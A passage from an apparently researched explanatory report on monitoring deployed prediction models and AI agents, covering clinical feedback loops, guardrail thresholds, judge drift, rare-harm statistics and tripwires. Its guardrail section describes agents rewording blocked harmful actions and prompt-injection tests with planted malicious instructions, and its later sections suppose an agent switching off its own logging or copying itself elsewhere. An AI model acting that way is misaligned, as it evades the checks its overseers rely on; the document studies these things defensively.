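On a different task, resetting the threshold did much worse. Brom used 1,428 monthly data series and a forecasting model that predicted whether the next value would be higher. The promise was that at least 70 percent of accepted predictions would be right in every month. Learn then Test, which reset its threshold using the previous 12 months, broke that promise in 42 percent of months. Discounted estimates for each confidence group never broke it, but they accepted only 382 predictions per 1,000, compared with 790 for Learn then Test. A threshold fitted to a year of pooled data can meet the target on average and still miss it in particular months. The group estimates were safer partly because every accepted group had to reach 70 percent, while the promise applied only to all accepted predictions combined.

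The loop looked better on news headlines from 2012 to 2022, where drift from year to year was mostly mild. It had the lowest average cost of the nine rules in nine of ten transitions. The preregistered summary counts only the five transitions in which the frozen model lost at least 2 points of accuracy. Over those five, the loop's cost per headline was 0.27 lower than that of calendar retraining, but the interval ran from 0.58 lower to 0.04 higher, so the test detected no difference. In the transition with the largest loss of accuracy, Learn then Test per window had the lowest cost, at 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the loop and 1.64 for calendar retraining.

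The main drift test used short requests with five options and one artificial change per stream. The rules could rank differently with longer texts, slow drift or several changes in a row. The tuning range was also too narrow for recalibration. When Brom let it forget old data faster, it kept the accuracy promise more often after the harmful changes.

The work has one author and no known replication. Brom designed the loop, and the criterion was public before the runs, so the loop's failure is more credible than a success would have been. These reasons don't apply to the ranking of the other rules. Brom has released the code and the results of the drift runs, so another team could rerun the streams with wider tuning ranges and with Learn then Test per window registered in advance as the expected winner.

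## What happens when intervening changes the data the monitor sees?

Brom fixed the streams of requests in advance, so a rule's actions could not affect later requests. In a hospital, acting on a model's warnings changes what happens to patients. For example, the sepsis warning system TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Clinicians who see a high estimate are more likely to give antibiotics, which prevents some of the predicted cases.

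Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40 percent risk. Clinicians treat 80 of them, which cuts those patients' risk to 10 percent. The hospital will see about 16 cases instead of 40, eight among the treated patients and eight among the 20 untreated. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will think the model overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5.

This effect, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes they are about, is called performativity. It can make a sensible response to an alarm harmful. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the new model will estimate such patients' risk at 16 percent. If clinicians treat only patients above 20 percent, they will stop treating this group, and the 40 cases will return. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the subject, defines a model feedback loop as a situation in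 which the model's training or validation data depend on decisions that people based on its earlier predictions.

### Why untreated patients can mislead

Checking the model only on patients who received standard care avoids outcomes changed by intervention, but it leaves mostly patients with low predicted risk. The mix of these patients also changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less.

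Suppose the model rates 900 of 1,000 patients as low risk and 100 as high risk. It is wrong for 5 percent of the low-risk patients, who have the event, and for 30 percent of the high-risk patients, who would not have it even without treatment. The table shows what a monitor that tracks only untreated patients would report if clinicians treated only the high-risk patients.

| High-risk patients treated | True error rate for high-risk patients | Error rate among all untreated patients |
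|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 30% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5% |

In the last row, the model has become much worse for the patients who matter most, yet its measured error rate is lower than in the first row. Conversely, if clinicians lost trust in the model and stopped treating anyone, the measured rate would rise to 7.5 percent with no change in the model. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) simulated clinicians who began to follow a model's predictions more closely while the model stayed equally good. A CUSUM on the overall error rate then raised far more false alarms than its target allowed.

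### When the untreated patients are enough

Feng and colleagues instead compare patients who have the same predicted risk. Among patients with a score of 70 percent, for example, the monitor tracks the share of untreated patients who have the event. This share doesn't depend on how many patients clinicians treat, but it can depend on which ones. They prove that an ordinary monitoring procedure remains valid if either of two conditions holds:

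- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This holds if clinicians go by the score alone. If they also use recorded facts such as age, the monitor can compare patients who match on those facts too.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Clinicians may use information that the monitor lacks, as long as the resulting bias stays the same. Suppose they pick out the sickest patients with a score of 70 percent, so that only 60 percent of the untreated ones have the event. The level is then 10 points too low. But if it falls to 45 percent, the risk at that score has still fallen by 15 points.

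The second condition fails if clinicians change how they use their private information. Clinicians who begin to distrust the model may rely more on their own judgement, and the gap could widen from 10 points to 20. The wider gap would look like a fall in risk, or hide a real rise. In the worst case Feng and colleagues simulated, clinicians changed their behaviour at the moment the model deteriorated, and CUSUM's chance of detecting the deterioration dropped by 30 percent. A hospital can't confirm either condition from its records, because nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

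### A CUSUM against a Bayesian monitor

Feng and colleagues built a score-based CUSUM that, unlike the CUSUM in the earlier examples, doesn't require the error rates before and after a fault. In its simplest form, it adds up the differences between outcomes and predicted risks. A patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent adds 0.8 if the event happens and subtracts 0.2 if it doesn't, so the sum stays near zero while the predictions are right. The monitor calculates this sum from every possible starting point up to the present and takes the largest absolute value.

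To set the alarm limits, the monitor simulates outcomes for the same patients, assuming nothing has changed. It then sets the limits so that the simulated sums have a 10 percent chance of exceeding them at least once during the monitoring period. If the model's initial accuracy is unknown, the monitor estimates it from earlier patients and adjusts the limits for the uncertainty. The false-alarm rate still exceeded 10 percent when there were few initial patients.

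The competing Bayesian method calculates the posterior probability that a change has happened. Its prior gave a 50 percent chance of no change during the period. The researchers also set its prior for the size of the shift close to the actual size, which a hospital would not know.

The two versions of the study report different results. In the 2022 preprint, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues), the Bayesian monitor gave similar results to the CUSUM when its priors were suitable. In the 2024 version, the CUSUM detected more shifts in most simulations, even though the Bayesian monitor had a well-informed prior.

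The Bayesian monitor did poorly partly because its model was misspecified, allowing for only one change in the data. When clinicians changed their behaviour at a different time from the monitored model's deterioration, the data changed twice, and the monitor's chance of detecting the deterioration fell by more than 40 percent. However, it had done much worse than the CUSUM in this simulation even before the second change, possibly because the software had difficulty computing the posterior. It is also unclear how evenly the researchers matched the two monitors, because they report tuning the Bayesian alarm limit to match the CUSUM's false-alarm rate, but their appendix describes a fixed limit.

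The clearest difference was in computing time. The CUSUM ran in seconds, while the Bayesian monitor took hours because its software recalculated the whole posterior after every observation. This is a drawback of the software rather than of Bayesian monitoring in general. With right-or-wrong labels and a suitable prior, a monitor can update its estimate with a few additions. The model in this study has no such shortcut because it relates outcomes to predicted risks through a logistic curve.

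A few hours' wait would hardly matter to a hospital that adds a few patients a day, but it matters more when a team tests a monitor before use, because checking a false-alarm rate takes hundreds of simulated runs. At three hours each, 500 runs would take one computer two months.

### Models that keep learning

Feng and colleagues also monitored models that retrained continually while their environment stayed the same. The table uses figures from the preprint to show the share of runs in which the CUSUM raised an alarm. The target was 10 percent.

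| Model | Change measured in percentage points | Change measured in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Boosted trees | 19% | 24% |

The Bayesian monitor had similar rates. In the 2024 version, no rate exceeded 20 percent.

Some of these alarms pointed to real flaws. Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, stayed slightly miscalibrated even after a standard correction. Log odds also magnify small errors in probabilities near zero, as they did in the Scientist AI guardrail. Feng and colleagues recommend using percentage points instead, which are more meaningful to users and less sensitive to a slightly wrong model.

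When the environment did change, retraining could delay or prevent an alarm. In the preprint, retraining delayed the median alarm after a large shift by 80 observations, because it had made the model's errors smaller and harder to detect but had not yet corrected them. As a result, another 80 patients received predictions from a faulty model before the alarm. After a smaller shift, fewer than half of the runs with retraining led to an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model and no alarm was needed. The size of the delay depends on the set-up. In the 2024 version, retraining was again slow to correct a large shift but did not delay the alarm much.

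### Too much trust

A model can be harder to monitor when clinicians follow it closely. In one simulation in the preprint, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent and almost nobody below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, this over-trust substantially delayed the alarm, because nearly all the patients who would have revealed the problem were treated. Trust made little difference when the model deteriorated equally for patients with very low and very high risk.

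The delay can be long. Suppose a monitor needs 50 untreated high-risk patients to detect a problem, and one patient in ten is at high risk. If clinicians treat half of the high-risk patients, 1,000 patients have to arrive before the monitor can detect the problem. If they treat 95 percent, 10,000 have to arrive.

Statistical weighting can't make up for the missing patients. A common method weights each untreated patient by the inverse of their chance of going untreated, so a patient with a 5 percent chance counts as 20 patients. Feng and colleagues tested a CUSUM that used this weighting and gave it the true chances, which a hospital would have to estimate. With high trust, it never detected the shift.

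### An alarm during the pandemic

The researchers also applied both monitors to records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using operations from January 2018 to May 2019, and started monitoring it in December 2019. Both monitors raised an alarm in late 2020, and in both charts the change appears to have begun around May 2020.

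Feng and colleagues offer three possible explanations: new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and effects of the virus on patients' health. The new practices could also have broken the conditions for valid monitoring. The study counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. If the new practices changed which patients received a second drug, for reasons missing from the records, the monitors could have raised an alarm even if the model's performance had not declined.

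This is one stream with no known date of change, so it can't show which monitor is more accurate. The researchers ran the model on old records, so clinicians never saw its predictions, and the test covers the problem of selective treatment but not a model that changes treatment. When the researchers retrained the model continually and started monitoring in October 2020, neither monitor raised an alarm. The retrained model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, still not far above chance (0.5). A model can pass this kind of monitoring and still be of little use, because the monitors check only whether its predicted risks are right on average.

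### Would random treatment help?

A hospital could avoid both conditions by deciding some treatments at random, because random assignments don't depend on information about patients that the monitor lacks. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates this choice for a model that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. The treatment decision is whether to schedule a follow-up appointment, and the monitor uses either clinicians' own decisions or random assignments that favour the recommended option.

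The researchers combined each data source with three measures of the model's performance:

1. how often its "high risk" and "low risk" verdicts are right on average
2. how often they are right within chosen patient groups
3. whether its predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks in any of those groups

Random assignment sped up detection only when the shift affected patients with a follow-up appointment, the less common option. It slowed detection when the shift affected the others. This happened because the monitor received more patients with an appointment and fewer without one. If 10 percent of patients normally get an appointment, collecting 50 of them takes 500 patients. Raising the share to 30 percent cuts that to about 170, but collecting 50 patients without an appointment then takes 71 patients instead of 56.

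The choice of measure mattered more. Among the methods that adjusted for clinicians' decisions, the third measure consistently detected the most shifts, and it did about equally well with either data source. But its alarms may reflect a flaw the model had from the start. A monitor that made no adjustment was fastest when the shift affected everyone, partly because the model's measured accuracy had already dropped when the hospital introduced it. In other settings, this monitor was among the slowest.

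Feng and colleagues conclude that the third measure with ordinary data is a reasonable choice for this model. However, the simulation could not test the main benefit of random assignment, which is protection when the first condition fails. That condition held because the simulated clinicians based their decisions only on recorded patient facts, the model's output and factors unrelated to the patient.

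### When an agent reacts to being blocked

Blocking an AI agent's action can also change what the agent does next. Suppose a guardrail misses 10 percent of the harmful actions on a fixed test list. If an agent rewords a blocked action and tries again, up to five attempts in all, and the misses are independent, a harmful action gets through 41 percent of the time. Blocking can also lead agents to comply. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, agents probably used the error messages to find permitted alternatives.

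Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that an operator can't tell these cases apart from data collected without blocking. The proof compares two agents that each propose two actions:

- The first action is harmful with the same probability, q, for both agents.
- If the guardrail allows the first action, both agents follow it with a harmless one, so their records look the same.
- If the guardrail blocks the first action, agent A follows with a harmless one, while agent B proposes a harmful one with probability p.

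The guardrail's score is the same for every action, so it can't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. To rule out all harm, the guardrail must block each agent's first action and also agent B's second. With q at 0.2 and p at 0.5, this means an average of 0.8 needless blocks per run for agent A and 1.3 for agent B. The guardrail's measured error rates are the same for both agents, so they don't reflect this difference.

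If the operator does know how the agent reacts, the best threshold changes. In the notation of the single-decision formula, Ray's rule is to block when

p ≥ (c_F + Γ) / (c_F + c_M).

Here p is again the probability of harm, and Γ is the expected future loss after blocking minus the expected future loss after allowing. If Γ is zero, this is the earlier formula, and the threshold is 0.09 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With the same ratio, the threshold rises to 0.18 if blocking leads to later trouble as bad as one false alarm. It falls to about 0.05 if blocking instead steers the agent to a safer route and reduces future loss by half the loss from a false alarm.

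Ray also worked out the best rules for a small two-step model in which a blocked agent may retry, with a 5 percent limit on the risk of harm. The expected cost was 1.137 for a fixed threshold, 0.863 for a rule that used only the current score and the step number, and 0.551 for a rule that used the whole history. The whole-history rule had about half the expected cost of the fixed threshold, but it used an exact model of how the agent reacts. An operator of a real agent would have to estimate those reactions.

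Ray looked for such reactions in practice by running a small language-model agent on tasks that contained planted malicious instructions, with no guardrail and with each of two guardrails. Each column of the table covers 949 runs.

| | No guardrail | Strict guardrail | Lighter guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Malicious instruction carried out | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
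| User's task completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

In a separate set of 389 tasks, Ray compared runs of the same task with and without a guardrail. Under the lighter guardrail, 22 malicious instructions succeeded that had failed without it, and 29 failed that had succeeded without it. The result therefore changed in 51 tasks, although the total number of successes fell by only seven. Under the strict guardrail, five instructions changed from failure to success and 34 from success to failure.

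Ray takes the cases that went wrong only with a guardrail as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. This follows only if the agent otherwise acts the same way each time it gets the same task. If its output varies at random, some of these cases would occur by chance, and a second set of runs without a guardrail would show how many. Either way, Ray is right to recommend testing a guardrail by rerunning the same tasks with it switched on, and reporting whether the agent can see that it has been blocked.

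### When the judge shapes the system

A monitor can also affect the system when people use the monitor's scores to tune it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output. In research the paper cites, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a missing fact. A judge could therefore miss that an AI scribe's note leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the team keeps whichever scribe prompt scores highest, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve.

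Their article presents an argument and does not test this loop in a hospital, but it cites some evidence for the loop. In one study, researchers trained a medical model on a judge's scoring rubric. Judges that used a rubric then preferred the trained model, while judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the notes the judge did not flag. They also want the team to set rollback criteria in advance, based on clinical performance, so that the team reverses a bad update even if the judge's scores have risen.

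The judge can also change. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A threshold on the number of confirmed errors would have triggered an alarm even though the scribes had not changed. Regularly having the judge re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled notes would reveal such a change.

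### The price of an exception

A reviewer can often judge a blocked output by reading it, so a team can measure many false alarms without releasing anything. Other harms depend on what happens afterwards, and a team can measure those directly only by withholding the intervention in some cases.

A team can first check whether its interventions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for this, called OP-AB, which tries interventions on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. A team can repeat the test, since the effect of predictions on outcomes may change over time.

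Measuring the size of the effect takes more cases and can cause harm. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 actions a month and the team lets a random 2 percent of them through. If four of these 20 actions cause harm, the team can estimate that about 200 of the 1,000 would have caused harm, with a standard error of about 90. To halve that error, the team would have to release 80 actions instead of 20, and about 16 of them would cause harm.

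Learning how an agent reacts to being blocked is much safer. The operator can tell Ray's two agents apart just by blocking some first actions at random and watching what the agent does next. This reduces the agent's usefulness somewhat, but it lets no additional harmful action through.

A milder option in medicine is for clinicians to treat some patients without seeing the model's advice. The preprint by Feng and colleagues cites a proposal to do this "when it is deemed ethical". These patients still receive ordinary care, and comparing them with the other patients shows whether the advice improves outcomes overall. Withholding the advice is hard to justify for a system such as TREWS, which has already been found to reduce deaths in hospital.

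Random exceptions add the least expected loss near the threshold for acting, where acting and holding back have almost the same expected loss. If the threshold is 0.09 and the probability of harm is 0.12, the expected loss from holding back is 0.32 higher than from acting, in units of one false alarm. At a probability of 0.6, it is 5.6 higher. But the probabilities come from the model under test, so a case that looks close to the threshold may be far more dangerous than estimated. Exceptions near the threshold also provide little information about the highest-risk cases, which the monitor doesn't see because of over-trust.

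## What can a rule rest on when the harm is rare or has never occurred?

The methods described so far learn from harms that happen at least now and then. For the worst outcomes, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records, an operator may have only expert opinion and a history without failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without harm. If 0.3 percent of its runs were harmful, the chance of this result would be about 5 percent, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is therefore 0.3 percent. As a rule of thumb, this bound is 3 divided by the number of runs when none were harmful.

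An expected rate, unlike an upper bound, requires a prior. With a uniform prior, the expected rate after 1,000 clean runs is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. With a prior worth one harmful run in 10,000, it is 1/11,000, or about 0.009 percent. This elevenfold difference comes entirely from the prior. An operator with a million runs a month would expect about 1,000 harmful runs under the first prior and about 90 under the second. After 100,000 clean runs, the two estimates would differ by only about 10 percent.

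Few tests are that large. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tested. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence of safety a clean result provides at different harm rates. The middle column is for a test the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests. The last column gives the number of prompts a model must pass without a failure to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100.

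| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 92,097 |

The factor of 100 comes from comparing how bad the two possible errors are, as in the single-decision formula. It applies if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test. If the odds were ten to one against danger, a factor of 10 would be enough, and the test would need about 4,600 prompts instead of 9,204. The required size of the test therefore also depends on a prior. Kaur's figures also assume that a safe model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If the safe model's rate were close to zero, about half as many prompts would be enough.

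Test prompts are rarely independent, because developers write many of them from the same templates. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, 1,000 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 530 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 0.3 to nearly 0.6 percent.

A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an example from Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. These success rates are invented. To measure the rate for unsafe models, a laboratory would have to run the campaign against a model it knows to be unsafe, and few report doing so.

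### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Rarity also weakens alarms. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful runs and flags 1 percent of the others. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, uses the standard formula for the share of alarms that are true:

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate),

where π is the share of runs that are harmful. The result here is 0.9 percent. In a million runs, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, about 111 for each true one.

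At five minutes each, checking all the alarms takes about 840 hours, or a month's work for about five people. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 percent of the time, so reviewers can easily stop looking closely. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, cites a finding that a risk-scoring tool hardly changed how often US courts detained defendants before trial. The paper suggests that judges may have sensed how little they could learn from a "high-risk" flag. The finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

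Under the single-decision formula, such an alarm still justifies a review if missing a harmful run is more than 111 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 percent is also generous. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), language-model monitors judged whether an agent had done something its user should hear about, and they wrongly flagged between 12 and 88 percent of the cases that needed no report. The monitor with the 12 percent rate caught 76 percent of the cases that did need one. If 1 case in 10,000 needed a report, that monitor would raise about 1,600 false alarms for each true one. Each rate comes from only 50 cases, though, and everyday runs may be easier to judge.

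A detector with a good overall score can still raise far more false alerts than true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUC of 0.88. At a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for each true one when 2 percent of runs were attacks. If only 0.1 percent were attacks, the ratio would be about 250 to one. The ratio also depends on the kind of harmless run. With attacks at 2 percent, the detector raised about 8 false alerts per true one when the harmless runs were ordinary, and about 25 when they were chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks.

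A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged runs. It confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms are true. However, the two checks together miss 19 harmful runs instead of 10. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in surveillance systems that require several matching signs before they flag a person. The gain is much smaller if the same features mislead both checks. For example, if the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 62 false alarms would remain for each true one.

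The team can also use the second check to sort alarms instead of dismissing them, as *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes. If the two checks' errors are independent, the first 181 alarms would contain 81 of the 90 true ones. The other nine would be among the remaining 9,908, which the team could sample at random and check.

When harm is rare enough, an operator can't measure how good the monitor is. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) registered a test of how often a live monitor's alarms would be true. The monitor raised no alarms in 12 days, so its precision couldn't be calculated. Nor was the test long enough to show that false alarms are rare, since 12 days without one are compatible with false alarms on up to 22 percent of days. The developers had to rely on a prepared set of cases for evidence that the monitor could catch anything.

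### Taking the worst prior that fits

When the prior matters this much, an operator may prefer to state only the part of it that the evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues, starts from a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Many priors fit this belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim the operator wants to make.

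Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and the prior confidence is θ. After n runs without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ on the rate ε, the highest that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above p, because the unacceptable rates closest to p are the ones most likely to survive a clean test. The operator's confidence in the claim is then at least

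θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. They calculate how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to give 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver (about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles). With 90 percent prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, it needs 69 million miles. With 10 percent prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million.

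If the operator of the agent with 1,000 clean runs was 80 percent confident before those runs that at most 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, the operator can now be at least 91 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 1,730 clean runs, compared with 2,995 in the classical calculation.

With this method, the operator doesn't have to choose the shape of a prior but still has to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be safe. A car maker may be able to answer this for a simple emergency brake, but the developer of a new language model has few comparable systems with long records. The method also can't support a claim that the rate is below ε, however many tests are run without a failure, because the worst prior puts no probability there.

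Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior depends on the question. For example, the worst prior for "is the failure rate below p?" differs from the worst prior for "will the next 1,000 runs be clean?", and using the prior for one question to answer the other can make the result too optimistic. They also cite work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably.

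Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor whose log counts its errors without separating false alarms from misses. They show that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Expert estimates in a network

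When a harm has never occurred, experts may find it easier to judge the steps that lead to it than its overall probability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack risk. Each multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. A Bayesian network links these factors to the hardest task an AI system can solve on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers draw thousands of random values from the experts' estimated ranges to get a distribution of yearly damage.

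The inputs to a risk model can be very uncertain. In one ransomware model, three lines of reasoning gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 for the number of attempts a ten-person criminal group makes in a year without AI. The researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. At a success rate of about 10 percent, that is 20 successful break-ins a year, with a range of about 8 to 50.

By the models' estimates, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating five cybersecurity experts. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the researchers also asked nine human experts, whose estimates of the increase in damage could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the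 humans'. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70 percent lower is enough to produce an elevenfold difference.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. The models are more useful for identifying which step the experts disagree about, and so which test to run next. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that researchers have used Bayesian networks in other fields with little data, such as the study of ship collisions. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that risk modelling for advanced AI is nascent and that the limits of expert judgement in this area are underexplored. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists how to collect expert estimates and how to validate the models among the open questions.

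### Deciding without probabilities

An operator who trusts none of these probabilities can use the minimax regret rule, which *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces to Wald and Savage around 1950. An action's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the loss of the best action in that situation. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose an agent behaves strangely, and the cause is either a harmless bug or a dangerous fault. The table lists hypothetical losses for three responses.

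| Response | Loss if harmless | Loss if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Restrict the agent | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Shut down | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret recommends restricting the agent. A rule that minimizes the largest loss would recommend a shutdown, since 20 is less than 30 or 100. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that under the second rule, a disaster can determine the choice even if the options hardly differ in how well they cope with it. Minimax regret avoids this problem by counting only the loss that a better choice would have prevented.

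Neither rule uses a probability, but the recommended action, restricting the agent, has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of a dangerous fault is between about 5 and 62 percent. An operator who thinks a dangerous fault is far less likely than that should disagree with the recommendation.

Deciding which remote possibilities to include in the list of situations also requires a judgement about probability. Suppose someone adds a third cause, in which the agent is trying to copy itself elsewhere, with losses of 1,000, 300 and 20. The largest regret from restricting the agent rises to 280, and the rule now leads to a shutdown. This would happen even if everyone put the chance of the third cause at one in a million, although a chance that small would change the expected losses by at most about a thousandth of a unit.

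The precautionary principle favours the safer option when the other could bring unpleasant surprises. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes this precise by adding a state for everything nobody has thought of and giving it a weight. In one version, the safer option wins if this weight, multiplied by the option's smallest possible advantage in the unknown state, exceeds the other option's weighted advantage in the known states. If a new feature has a weighted advantage of 4 units in the known states, and a surprise would do at least 100 units more harm with the feature than without it, the operator should hold the feature back once the weight exceeds 0.04. The weight isn't formally a probability, but it affects the decision in the same way, and no data determine it.

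### What a tripwire assumes

A precautionary trigger turns this caution into a standing rule by specifying in advance how to respond to each sign of danger. Developers of the most advanced AI systems have used such triggers for dangerous capabilities. A tripwire specifies the response to a single event. For example, an operator might shut an agent down the first time it tries to switch off its own logging.

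A rule that requires a shutdown whenever a run includes an attempt to switch off logging contains no probability. But anyone who defends it is assuming, knowingly or not, that such an attempt makes danger likely enough to justify the shutdown, and that depends on how often harmless runs include one too. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, and half of the dangerous runs include an attempt. If 1 harmless run in 100,000 also includes one, a run with an attempt has an 83 percent chance of being dangerous. If 1 harmless run in 1,000 does, the chance is only about 5 percent.

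Defenders of tripwires can reply that this judgement is easier to inspect than a risk model. A board can discuss one event and one response in a meeting, whereas each human expert for the ransomware model had to supply 50 estimates, each with a range and a justification. The most important number behind the tripwire, how often harmless runs trip it, can also be measured without any harm occurring. About 300,000 ordinary runs without a trip would show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

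Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that numbers make a judgement open to inspection. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none follows, reviewers can look for the mistake, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to prove wrong. They also object that a capability threshold doesn't measure risk, so it doesn't show how much a safeguard helps.

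Both sides have a point because they are concerned with different errors. Ordinary operation reveals a trigger that goes off too easily, but not one that dangerous runs fail to set off. To find the second kind, a team needs an account of how harm could occur, which a risk model supplies. An operator can keep the simple trigger and record the probability of danger that would justify the response. Critics can then dispute that number, and the rule still works without anyone calculating it during an emergency.

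### A new version

These estimates describe one version of a system in one use. A clean record in that use is not evidence about a new use unless there is reason to think the two uses are alike. Kaur notes that a request that is rare in the test can be common among users, so even a long clean test gives no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment. The same problem applies to a new version, because retraining can change how a model behaves on requests it used to handle safely.

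Even a small doubt about whether a new version behaves like the old one can outweigh a long clean record. Suppose an agent had 10,000 clean runs, which put its expected harm rate at about 0.01 percent. The operator is 90 percent sure that the new version has the same rate, but sees a 10 percent chance that 1 percent of its runs are harmful. The new version's expected harm rate is then about 0.11 percent, and almost all of that comes from the 10 percent chance. Even if the old version had ten million clean runs, the new version's expected rate would still be about 0.1 percent.

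Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing such doubt adds for the self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If its makers were certain that a new version was no worse, the new version would need no further testing. If they were 99 percent confident, it would need to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a fatality, and if they were 80 percent confident, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed because the makers no longer have 90 percent confidence in the design itself, only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

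Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the amount of testing the new one needs. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, so the worst prior puts more weight on the possibility that the new version is worse.

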